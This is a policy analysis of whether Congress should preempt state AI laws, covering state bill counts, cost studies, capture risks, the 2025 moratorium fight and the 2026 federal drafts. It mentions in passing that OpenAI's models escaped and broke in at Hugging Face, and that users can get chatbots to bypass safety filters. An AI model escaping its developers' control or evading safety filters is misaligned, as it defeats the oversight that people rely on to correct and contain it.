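Illinois could copy California's law and add audits because no federal law stopped it. Supporters of preemption think states should not have that freedom over a technology that companies build once and sell everywhere. *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) asked Congress to override state AI laws, or at least to pause new ones. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics made an economic case for a moratorium in an article for the Washington Legal Foundation (2025). Most opponents of preemption accept that fifty sets of rules would be a nuisance, but they doubt that fifty sets exist and that Congress would replace state laws with anything as good.

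### What the bill counts include

Legislators introduced the 1,000 bills in Frazier and Thierer's title in just over four months of 2025. Most were state bills, which usually fail. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 state AI bills for the whole year, of which 144 became law.

| What the law does | Laws enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Restricts particular harmful uses, above all deepfakes | 67 |
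| Puts specific duties on private developers or users of AI | 28 |
| Creates no duties, for example by setting up a study group | 27 |
| Covers only the government's own use of AI | 22 |

About 2 percent of the bills became laws that impose specific duties on private companies, and most of those laws are narrow. Only two, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, deal with frontier safety. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) reports that Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, said only a few dozen of the 1,000 bills were substantive regulation.

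Even the number of enacted laws depends on what counts as an AI law. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 for 2025 (Brennen 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). The Institute for Family Studies counted 276 enacted bills, including state budgets that funded AI research.

The large number of bills still matters to a company's lawyers, who have to follow them before they know which will pass. Stout argues that pending bills alone can discourage investment. But no one can tell from the number of bills what the resulting laws cost or whether they differ.

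By July 1, 2026, states had enacted another 109 AI laws. Brennen counts 14 on companion chatbots, eight from states under full Republican control and six from states under full Democratic control. Illinois was the only state close to passing a frontier safety law. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that the requirements in chatbot bills have become more aggressive. The patchwork argument is therefore stronger for a company that sells chatbots to teenagers than for one that trains frontier models, although the same company may do both.

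### What the cost estimates assume

Supporters of preemption often cite a cost of more than $1 trillion over ten years. The figure comes from Castro, Dascoli and Diebold (2022), in *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, and it concerns privacy laws, not AI laws. The three worked for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. They first gave each state x a score for how much privacy law restricts its businesses:

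S_x = R_x + Σ d_j·R_j

R_x is the number of restrictions in the state's own law. The sum adds the restrictions R_j of every other state j, weighted by d_j, state j's share of the country's consumer products, consumer finance and advertising industries. The researchers adjusted the score for how heavily each industry relies on software and compared the result with profits. A one-point increase was associated with a 0.39 percent fall in profits. They then estimated that if all 50 states passed their own privacy laws over 15 years, other states' laws would cost $98 billion to $112 billion a year.

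The formula adds up other states' restrictions without adjusting for overlap. If California and Colorado both require companies to delete a customer's data on request, one deletion system may satisfy both states, but the formula counts two restrictions. The estimate so assumes much of the duplication whose cost it reports. In a later ITIF report, Ash Johnson (2026) found more significant areas of agreement than disagreement among the broad state privacy laws, which makes 50 unique laws look less likely.

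Stout applies the ITIF figure to AI by analogy. He also cites a study by the economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, which found that French labour rules for companies with at least 50 employees worked like a 2.5 percent tax on profits and cut innovation by 5.4 percent. The study supports the view that regulation can discourage innovation, but did not compare uniform rules with differing ones.

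The best-known estimate of an actual AI law's effects is that Colorado's 2024 act would leave the state with about 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030. The Common Sense Institute (2025) calculated this with an economic model, assuming that the act would raise production costs by 1 percent in six industries. It chose 1 percent to illustrate a minimal burden and did not measure the actual increase. Its separate estimates for AI developers and the technology sector range from 328 to 30,359 jobs, depending on how it applied research about the GDPR's effect on venture capital.

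The U.S. Chamber of Commerce extended the Colorado estimate to the whole country. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) report that a 1 percent decline in productivity could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs and reduce GDP by up to $53.7 billion by 2030. They write that the institute "projects" this decline, but the institute used the 1 percent as an input to its model. The Chamber also applied one Colorado-style law everywhere, so its total measures the cost of a strict law and includes no cost from differences between states. A federal copy of the Colorado act would cost just as much. Colorado replaced the act in 2026 with one built around transparency and consumer rights, according to Goodwin (2026).

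A better estimate would separate the work that states' rules have in common from the work each state adds. If complying with the first state's law costs F, and each further state adds a fraction s of that cost, then complying with n states costs

F × [1 + (n − 1)s]

Suppose F is $5 million and three states have frontier laws. If each state after the first adds 5 percent of F, the developer pays $5.5 million, $500,000 of it because of the patchwork. If every state requires completely separate work, the developer pays $15 million, $10 million of it because of the patchwork. None of these studies measures s, so the text of the laws is the best available guide to it.

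### How far the frontier laws conflict

In *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse* (June 2025), Kristin O'Donoghue, then a junior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, knew of no clear case in which a company could not obey two states' AI laws at once. But O'Donoghue thought the differences between the laws were costly, especially for startups. Colorado and Utah, for example, required different disclosures. Companies can also comply simultaneously with the frontier AI laws that states passed later.

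| Duty | Where states differ | How a large developer can obey them all |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Hardly at all between California and New York | Write one document that meets both acts |
| Report a critical safety incident | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Report to both within 72 hours |
| File a disclosure statement and pay for supervision | New York only | File every two years and pay the charge |
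| Hire an independent auditor | Illinois only, from 2028 | Arrange one audit a year |

The developer pays for additional filings, lawyers and contact with a second and third regulator. It can comply with each duty in the table without violating another, and most of the work is the same in each state, so s is probably small for these laws.

The burden of complying with different state laws could grow. New York's office can add reporting duties by rule, and two regulators can interpret the same wording differently. Frazier and Thierer predicted that developers would have to find different auditors in different states to test their models on different metrics. Their example was the RAISE bill, which has no such audit in its final form, but Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement and Newsom's administration has recommended independent testing. The prediction will prove right if each state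 writes its own tests, but wrong if California accepts an Illinois audit.

Stout also argues that costs multiply because a nationwide company has to meet the most restrictive rule in every state. But when meeting the strictest rule satisfies the rest, as with reporting deadlines, the company pays to comply with only that rule. Costs multiply only when states require different kinds of work.

### Rules that cross state lines

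A company that follows the strictest state's rules everywhere avoids some duplication, but it also gives that state power over people who cannot vote there, such as a Texan who wants a powerful model sooner. Frazier and Thierer raise this objection to SB 1047, which would have let California shape AI development across the country because so many leading developers are based there. OpenAI has described the process approvingly. According to Engine, when OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, it called the result a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows.

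The more companies follow California's rules nationwide, the weaker the complaint about fifty different rules becomes. Evidence for that complaint usually counts against the complaint that California is imposing its rules on the whole country, though both can be partly true for different laws.

How much a state law's spillover matters also depends on what the law requires. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its safety framework, which Texans can read and which takes very little away from them. A shutdown order from California could deprive Texans of the product. A state that does nothing also affects its neighbours, because a cyberattack by an unsafe model can cross state borders.

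Stout, Frazier and Thierer add that AI is interstate by nature. A developer may train a model in one state on data from all fifty and run it on computers in several more, and it cannot sensibly train a separate model for Illinois. That is a good reason to have one national rule for training and testing, but a weaker reason to have one for how a Chicago employer uses software to reject local job applicants. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) draws roughly this line, arguing that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should police harmful uses such as fraud and discrimination within their borders. Under that division, federal law would displace SB 53, but many state consumer laws would survive.

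The interstate character of AI shows that Congress has the power to act. It does not tell us what states should do while Congress has not acted. Cars and food also cross state lines, and states regulate both. (Whether the Constitution itself limits state laws of this kind is a matter for the courts.)

### The race with China

Frazier and Thierer also warn that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the United States against China. Thierer told a congressional hearing that it would be like shooting ourselves in the foot as the race begins. Engineers have less time to improve models when they must answer state regulators, and even a small delay could matter if the leading American and Chinese developers are only months apart.

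SB 53 and the RAISE Act offer little support for the argument that states could delay new AI models, since neither law gives a state that power. A future state licensing law could. The federal government, however, did delay models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Brennen notes that the administration opposes state frontier laws while restricting new models itself.

A better security argument is that each state office that receives developers' confidential risk summaries is another target for foreign spies. A federal agency could also compare a report with classified intelligence, which a state office normally cannot do. These are reasons for a single federal channel for sensitive reports, but Congress could create one without voiding the rest of the state laws. Both acts already allow for an equivalent federal standard on incident reporting.

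### States as laboratories

The usual defence of state lawmaking is that states can try different rules and learn from one another. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, describe the states as places to test and compare approaches, which could improve later federal policy. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the Center for American Progress, notes that state approaches already range from Utah's supervised trials of new products to broader laws in Colorado and California.

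Colorado is the most useful case. Its governor, Jared Polis, signed the 2024 act while warning that a patchwork of such laws would deter competition, and asked Congress for a national approach. Other states were free to avoid what many people came to see as Colorado's mistake. New Mexico and Virginia considered similar bills and rejected them, and Colorado then scaled back its own law within two years of passing it. A similar federal law would have applied nationwide, and Congress rarely revises a law so quickly. But Colorado replaced its act before the original had produced any results, so states learned only from the argument over it.

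An article in Lawfare objects that most state laws are not real experiments because they have no expiry date or required review, and their effects reach people in other states. It makes an exception for SB 53, which requires regular assessment of its definitions. Spillover also removes the comparison group. If every developer follows New York's incident deadline nationwide, no models are built without that rule. Catastrophes are in any case too rare to show which state's safety law works best. States can still compare smaller things like the quality of incident reports and the cost of an audit.

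In *The Federalist's Dilemma* (2025), Evangelos Razis and James Cooper of George Mason University suggest a different kind of competition. Courts would honour a contract that names the state whose AI law applies. A company might choose Utah's rules, customers who disliked those rules could go elsewhere, and states would compete to write efficient laws. The idea works best when both parties to a contract are informed. It does little for a job applicant who never chose the employer's software, and nothing for the victim of a cyberattack who has no contract with the developer.

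### Acting early or waiting

States act faster than Congress. O'Donoghue notes that they acted against deepfake pornography before there was a federal law. Since the start of 2025, 16 states have passed companion-chatbot or similar laws. Stout replies that speed is not an advantage when nobody yet knows what a good rule looks like. A legislature that waits can decide later with better information, a benefit economists call option value.

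A hypothetical rule shows what this argument depends on. The rule is equally likely to be worth $300 million a year or to cost $200 million a year, and legislators will learn which after two years. The table gives the average result over ten years.

| Policy | Average result |
|---|---|
| Pass the rule now and repeal it if it proves harmful | $1.3 billion |
| Wait two years, then pass it only if it is good | $1.2 billion |
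| Pass it now and never repeal it | $500 million |
| Ban state rules for ten years, with no federal rule | $0 |

Waiting is better than acting if legislatures cannot undo their mistakes, and acting is slightly better if they can. The more likely the rule initially seems to be harmful, the stronger the case for waiting. But waiting has option value only if someone can act on the information when it arrives. Under a ten-year moratorium, states that learned after two years that the rule was good would have to do without it for another eight, unless Congress passed it. Stout's argument therefore supports a short pause much better than a long one.

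Temporary moratoriums often last longer than first planned. Supporters of a moratorium cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states for three years from taxing internet access. Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016. They also cite a 2004 law that kept the Federal Aviation Administration from writing safety rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft. Congress originally set that pause to end in 2012, but it now runs until 2028. Stout credits it with helping companies such as SpaceX to grow. However, the pause restricted a federal agency rather than the states, and it covered crew members and passengers who had agreed to fly. The agency could still regulate to protect people on the ground, who are more comparable to the victims of a catastrophe caused by AI.

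### What a pause would remove

O'Donoghue's main objection is that a moratorium stops state laws without replacing them. Even the tobacco companies accepted that they would need a federal warning label in return when they asked Congress in 1965 to override state rules on smoking.

Stout answers that general laws against fraud, discrimination and dangerous products would still apply. That is true, and many AI harms are familiar, but most of those laws work only after somebody has been hurt. Stout concedes that existential risks are a proper subject for Congress, but a moratorium alone would stop states from addressing them without ensuring that Congress did.

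Razis and Cooper make the best case for pausing state AI laws without a federal law to replace them. They worry that Congress will pass a bad AI law just to stop the states from regulating, and a moratorium would relieve that pressure. Alvarez wants to keep the pressure on Congress. In the 1990s, conflicting court decisions on the liability of online platforms helped push Congress to pass a national rule. Alvarez also accuses technology companies of opposing federal privacy bills that would have given them the uniform standard they say they want. A moratorium would remove one of the main reasons for Congress to write a law on frontier AI, which should concern anyone who thinks that law is urgent.

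A weak or narrow federal law can raise the same problem. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged one 2026 federal bill the best frontier safety framework yet proposed but harmful on balance as written, because it would have overridden so many other state laws.

Those other laws include much of what voters care about. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, examines which state laws the moratorium proposed in 2025 would have voided. The moratorium would probably have voided an Illinois ban on discriminatory AI in hiring and Utah's rule that businesses disclose their use of chatbots. Its effect on Texas's privacy law was uncertain, because that law lets people opt out of automated profiling. New Hampshire's limits on AI in state agencies would probably have survived. Alvarez adds that the Senate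 version dropped an exception for criminal law and could have blocked a Utah statute on AI-generated images of child abuse.

Haykel accepts that uniform rules can lower costs for startups and make the law clearer, but he objects to the breadth of the proposal. Careful drafting could answer much of this objection. Trump's December 2025 order, for example, listed child safety among the subjects that federal law should leave to the states. A ceiling limited to catastrophic risk from frontier models would have little effect on consumer law. But Frazier and Thierer want Congress to allow few exceptions, since each one restores part of the patchwork of state laws. The consumer argument is therefore a strong one against their version of preemption, though it is weak against a narrow version.

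### Which level is easier to capture

The evidence suggests that companies would find an individual state government easier to capture than the federal government. Most states have few technical experts, their legislators often work part-time, and fewer reporters cover them. Tech Policy Press warns that states, even California, may be less able than the federal government to resist the AI industry. Supporters of state authority, however, often assume that one federal regulator would be easier to capture than fifty state governments, since companies would have to win only once.

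Two studies from 2014 support this worry. In "Who Passes Business's 'Model Bills'?", Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that states whose legislators had less time, staff and experience were more likely to pass bills drafted by a business-backed group. Filipe Campante and Quoc-Anh Do found that states whose capitals are far from where most people live have more corruption and less newspaper coverage of state politics. The first finding applies less to California and New York than to most states because their legislatures are well staffed, but the second is still a concern because Sacramento and Albany are far from Los Angeles and New York City.

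The most direct comparison comes from banking, where federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a schedule the banks do not choose. "Inconsistent Regulators" (Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two treated the same bank under the same rules. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, and states with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. The paper linked the leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to a lack of resources. It found no sign that examiners were lenient in order to get jobs at banks. State officials can evidently be lenient with a local industry without being corrupt, and California has more reason than most states to worry about how its AI companies fare.

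Yet companies can find it harder to weaken the laws of many states than a single federal rule, even if each state is easier to influence. Suppose they have a 20 percent chance of weakening a federal rule and a 40 percent chance in each of three states. If the three outcomes are independent, the chance of weakening all three state laws is 6.4 percent, and a developer that sells nationwide must still obey any law that stays strong. The outcomes are not independent, because the same companies make the same arguments in each state, and New York rewrote its act to resemble California's. If the outcome were always the same in all three states, the chance would be 40 percent, twice the federal figure.

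The same arithmetic favours preemption when the danger is an overly strict rule. If each state has a 10 percent chance of passing such a rule, the chance that at least one of three does so is 27 percent, and at least one of fifty almost certainly will. People therefore have reason to prefer many legislatures if they mainly fear weak rules, and a single legislature if they mainly fear overly strict ones.

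### What happened when federal law shielded banks

Mortgage lending before 2008 shows what can happen when a federal agency blocks stricter state rules. Georgia passed a strong law against predatory loans in 2002. In 2003, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, declared them exempt from the law. In January 2004 it extended the exemption to most state laws that limited national banks' lending. The OCC is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, and a bank can choose between a federal and a state charter, so the agency had a financial reason to make its charter attractive. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC both moved their main American banks to federal charters that year, although JPMorgan was also merging with a company whose banks already had federal charters.

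In "Partial Deregulation and Competition" (2019), Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar studied the effect by comparing national banks in states that had laws against predatory lending with national banks in states that had none. The OCC's decision freed only the first group from state rules, and those banks made more loans with penalties for early repayment. Competing lenders that still had to obey state law responded by making more risky loans of other kinds.

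This supports the case against a ceiling, but preemption was only one part of the mortgage crisis. Nonbank lenders, which states could regulate, made a large share of the worst loans. Georgia also weakened its own new law under industry pressure, months before the OCC acted. In early 2003 the rating agency Standard & Poor's refused to rate securities that contained loans covered by the law, lenders threatened to leave, and the legislature gave way within weeks.

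Unlike a bank supervised by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), an AI developer could not switch to another supervisor. Its regulator might still depend on fees from a handful of companies.

### Why a ceiling raises the stakes

A federal ceiling makes the federal regulator more valuable to capture. Suppose strict safety duties cost a developer $50 million a year more than weak ones. Under a ceiling, a developer that persuades the regulator to weaken the federal rule saves $50 million a year. Under a floor, it saves almost nothing as long as New York keeps its own strict duties, because it still has to meet those. A company should therefore be willing to spend far more on lobbying under a ceiling. So should others who want to change the rule in their favor, including professions that fear competition from AI and officials who want leverage over developers.

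In the earlier example, companies would get weak rules everywhere 20 percent of the time under a ceiling. Under a floor, they would have to win in Washington and in all three states, which would happen about 1.3 percent of the time if the outcomes were independent. That figure would be higher if the outcomes were positively correlated, but it could never exceed 20 percent. However, a floor doesn't stop a state from going too far, so people who fear excessive rules want a ceiling despite the risk.

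Supporters of a ceiling can fairly reply that higher stakes attract watchdogs as well as lobbyists. Reporters and campaign groups can follow one federal agency more closely than fifty state governments, and they are less likely to miss a decision that affects the whole country.

If those defenders fail, though, a federal ceiling is much harder to fix, because states have to wait for Congress to change it. After the OCC's 2004 rule, Congress did not narrow the banks' exemption until the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, by which time millions of families had lost their homes.

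## Attempts in Congress to override or freeze state AI laws

Members of Congress have made at least five attempts since May 2025 to override or freeze state AI laws, and none has become law. The first two would have freed companies from state rules without setting federal ones. Later proposals would displace fewer state laws and impose duties on developers in return. These changes won over some Democrats but lost support elsewhere.

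### The ten-year ban in the House budget bill

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium to the budget bill that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last term covers software that scores loan applicants or ranks job candidates, so the ban would have reached far beyond chatbots and frontier models.

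The House text exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, general laws that treated AI like any comparable technology, and laws with criminal penalties. It imposed no safety requirements on developers.

The House passed the budget bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. The bill ran to more than a thousand pages and dealt mainly with taxes, Medicaid and border security, so the vote was a poor measure of the House's views on AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had, which would have defeated the bill.

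### Why the Senate version used broadband money

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. The Senate's Byrd rule limits what such a bill may contain. Each provision must change federal spending or revenue, and the change must not be "merely incidental" to some other policy. If any senator objects to a provision that breaks the rule, keeping it takes 60 votes. The House version would probably have broken the rule, because a plain ban on enforcing state AI laws has almost no effect on federal spending or revenue.

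Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal grants. His version added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet access. A state that wanted a share of the new money would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years.

This change helped the moratorium survive the Byrd rule but made it much weaker. It was no longer preemption in the strict sense, since a state could refuse the money and keep its laws. The pressure on states depended on how much they would lose by refusing. Democrats argued that the wording put at risk not only the new $500 million but also the original $42.45 billion, which Cruz denied. BEAD covers 56 states and territories, so the average one would have given up about $9 million if only the new money was at stake, but about $760 million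 if the whole programme was. California could easily have turned down the smaller sum. In late June the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, who advises on the chamber's rules, reportedly asked Cruz to make clear that only the $500 million was at stake.

### The five-year compromise and the 99–1 vote

Opposition grew while Cruz was rewriting the text. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the House ban, and 17 Republican governors signed a letter against the Senate version. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also had a state law to protect, the 2024 ELVIS Act, which lets musicians and others sue over AI imitations of their voices.

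On June 29 Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on child safety online, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But an exempted law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Child-safety groups objected that companies could have used this condition to challenge the exempted laws, because requiring companies to redesign their chatbots for children burdens AI almost by definition.

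Blackburn withdrew her support the next day. She said Congress should pass federal protections for children and artists before it stopped states from providing their own. She and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 at about four in the morning on July 1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium.

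The 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium overstates the Senate's opposition to preemption. Even Cruz, who had written the provision, voted to remove it. Republicans held 53 seats and the vice president could break a tie, so with every Democrat opposed, four Republican defections were enough to defeat the moratorium. Once its supporters expected to lose, voting for it would have achieved nothing and given future opponents material for attack ads. They also wanted to finish the budget bill, which passed later that day, 51 to 50.

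The amendment concerned a moratorium with no accompanying federal rules, so a senator who wanted a national standard with real duties could consistently vote to strike it. Both sponsors of the amendment seem to have held roughly that view. Blackburn published her own preemption bill within nine months, and Cantwell also supports a uniform federal standard, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). The vote is good evidence only that a moratorium without federal rules lacked a majority.

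### The defense bill of late 2025

The next attempt used the annual defense authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades and members dislike voting against. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to it. Trump backed the idea, saying that the country must have one federal standard instead of 50 state regimes.

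Leaders never published an agreed text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which state laws it would displace, for how long, or what would replace them. This was a serious weakness because the defense bill, unlike the budget bill, needed 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats had little reason to support overriding state laws without federal rules to replace them. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote against the proposal, and Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, publicly opposed it.

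On December 2, Scalise said that the defense bill was not the best place for the measure and that leaders would look for another. The final bill did not include the measure. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws on December 11, a few days after Congress published the bill's final text.

### The White House framework and Blackburn's bill

The December order had also told the president's advisers to recommend a law to Congress. On March 20, 2026, they published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. They asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", particularly those on the liability of AI developers, and not to create a new rulemaking agency. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026), the framework would also shield developers from lawsuits and ban government intervention in AI content.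 The technology industry praised the framework.

The liability proposals could have left someone injured by an AI model with no claim against its developer if Congress overrode state liability law without creating a federal right to sue. The 2025 moratorium, by contrast, had exempted general laws that treated AI like other technology. The framework was only a set of recommendations, though, and Bloomberg Government reported that a lack of consensus in Congress could doom it.

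Blackburn released her own draft bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, the same month. Its preemption is narrower because it would displace only state laws that conflict with its provisions. It would also impose more requirements on companies than the White House proposed, including a duty of care for AI developers and rules to protect children online. In June 2025, Blackburn had demanded that federal protections come before or together with limits on the states.

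Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, took a less direct approach in their Future of AI Innovation Act. The bill would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, and have it help agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung argues that federal agencies could then occupy the whole field of AI regulation and so preempt state law without an express clause. That seems doubtful, because voluntary practices would leave most of the field unregulated.

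### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had co-chaired the House's AI task force, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a preemption bill. He persuaded Lori Trahan, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her, according to the Institute for Law & AI. On June 4, 2026, they released a 269-page discussion draft with two more members from each party. The draft also covered research, cybersecurity and employment, and would, for example, require employers to say when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff.

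The frontier provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) follow SB 53 closely. They use the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue, require much the same safety frameworks and model-release reports, and keep California's 15-day and 24-hour deadlines for reporting incidents. The 15-day reports would go to CAISI.

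Some definitions are broader than California's. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July would probably have qualified. A "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" also counts. Taken literally, that could require a report every time a user persuades a chatbot to bypass a safety filter.

Other parts of the draft are weaker than the state acts. New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours, so the draft's 15-day deadline could delay a warning by 12 days. The draft would require CAISI to set up a channel for reports on risks from models that developers use internally, but it would not require developers to send any. The state acts normally require a summary every three months. The draft also excludes any company with revenue of $50 million or less. A laboratory below that limit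 could train a frontier model with no federal duties and also be freed from some or all of its state duties.

### What states would lose and keep

Under the preemption clause, no state or locality could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating the development of an AI model. States would keep their general laws, common-law remedies such as product liability, and laws on what happens "upon or after" a model's deployment. The clause would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

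*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, divides the affected laws into two groups. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act would be "federalized", because the draft adopts much of their content. Two California laws would simply be preempted: AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video. The bill itself does not make this distinction, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes. States could no longer enforce their laws in either group.

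The line between development and deployment would lead to lawsuits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the example of a chatbot law, which would probably survive if it governs how companies offer chatbots to the public but might not if it requires changes to how they train or test the model. Even with SB 53, California could argue that one of the law's main duties, publishing a report when releasing a model, concerns deployment and therefore survives.

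The timing also leaves a gap, because the three years of preemption run from enactment, but large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. If the draft became law on July 1, 2027, a developer could stop following New York's framework rules that day and need no federal framework until July 1, 2028. Since the federal duties also expire three years after enactment, they would apply in full for only two years. After they expire, state laws that legislatures had not repealed could come back into force. Trahan's office says the expiry date would force Congress to stay engaged. It would also give both sides a reason to bargain again, since companies' protection from state law would end on the same day as their federal duties.

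### Auditors, CAISI and penalties

The draft's main addition to the state acts is an audit system. Every large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by CAISI. Twice a year the auditor would check whether the developer was obeying the law and whether its precautions were good enough. It would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to CAISI.

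Unlike the state acts, the draft sets a standard for how safe a model must be. Precautions are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with each weighted by its likelihood and size. A model certain to bring $20 billion in benefits would pass despite a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $10 billion. Many people would refuse that gamble, especially if the benefits went to the developer's customers and the disaster struck somebody else. The draft does not specify how auditors should value a death or whether they should give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

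A developer that failed this test would face few consequences. The audit section penalises companies for refusing access, skipping reports, misleading CAISI or not hiring an auditor, but it names no penalty for inadequate precautions. Most of the pressure falls on the auditor, which can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be too dangerous. The draft protects auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

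CAISI would receive up to $100 million a year, nearly seven times its current $15 million, and could charge fees to auditors and large developers. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint its director. Eight days after the draft appeared, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which gave opponents a new reason to worry about how the department might use its influence. The draft also has a confidentiality clause that would bar any government from regulating an activity using information that companies gave CAISI about it. Read literally, the clause might prevent an attorney general from acting on an audit report, although other parts of the draft are clearly written with the expectation that attorneys general will do so.

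The federal draft would set a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and count each day as a new violation. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that this may be less strict than the state acts, which do not clearly cap the penalty for a continuing violation at $1 million a day. But the federal penalty looks heavier for a single long breach. A developer that left its framework unpublished for 100 days could owe $100 million under the draft, but perhaps only $1 million under SB 53 if a court treated the delay as one violation.

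State attorneys general could opt in to receive the confidential reports and could sue under the federal law. Trahan's office says this means the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". But a federal lawsuit would block or pause any state lawsuit over the same violation, so an administration could protect a favoured company by suing it first and agreeing to a small penalty. If the settlement bound both sides, states could no longer sue over that violation.

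### Reactions to the draft

Most safety and consumer groups opposed the draft because of preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation had begun advertising against it in Massachusetts, Trahan's state, before its release. Brad Carson, the group's president, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make federal standards a maximum rather than a minimum. In *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* (2026), the group said that the draft would freeze state laws protecting children, workers and consumers. This overstates the draft's effect, since many of those laws regulate the use of AI and would survive, but the worry has some basis because the line between development and use is uncertain.

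Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it offered too little to justify limiting the states. In Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, J.B. Branch called the draft a "disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". The claim that Big Tech is celebrating is doubtful, because the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition from industry groups as well as from labour and civil society.

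Anthropic asked for a narrow reading of preemption, with any ambiguity resolved in the states' favour. Jung takes this as a sign that the private sector was turning against preemption, but one company's request about wording does not show that, and Anthropic had already said it preferred a single federal standard.

House Democrats were a bigger obstacle. Their Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said that the draft could not serve as the basis for productive dialogue, and its co-chair Valerie Foushee of North Carolina denounced all efforts to preempt the states. The White House, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), had been sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. The draft therefore combined stronger duties than the administration wanted with more preemption than many Democrats would accept.

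### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors rewrote the frontier provisions and introduced them as a separate bill on July 23, the same week the escape of OpenAI's models made news. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, cited the escape as the kind of incident that should not be kept secret (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

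The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) classifies developers by AI spending as well as revenue. A developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It counts as very large if it earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. All large developers need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, but only very large ones need a licensed auditor to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

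Because the bill updates these figures every month, it would cover fast-growing companies sooner than the state acts do. A laboratory that spent $5 billion and earned $40 million would still be exempt from the framework and audit rules, but it would have to publish a report when it released a model, because the bill removes the revenue minimum for that duty.

Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The official would have to consider advances in efficiency, which let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power. The natural response to such advances would be to lower the computing threshold, but only Congress could do that.

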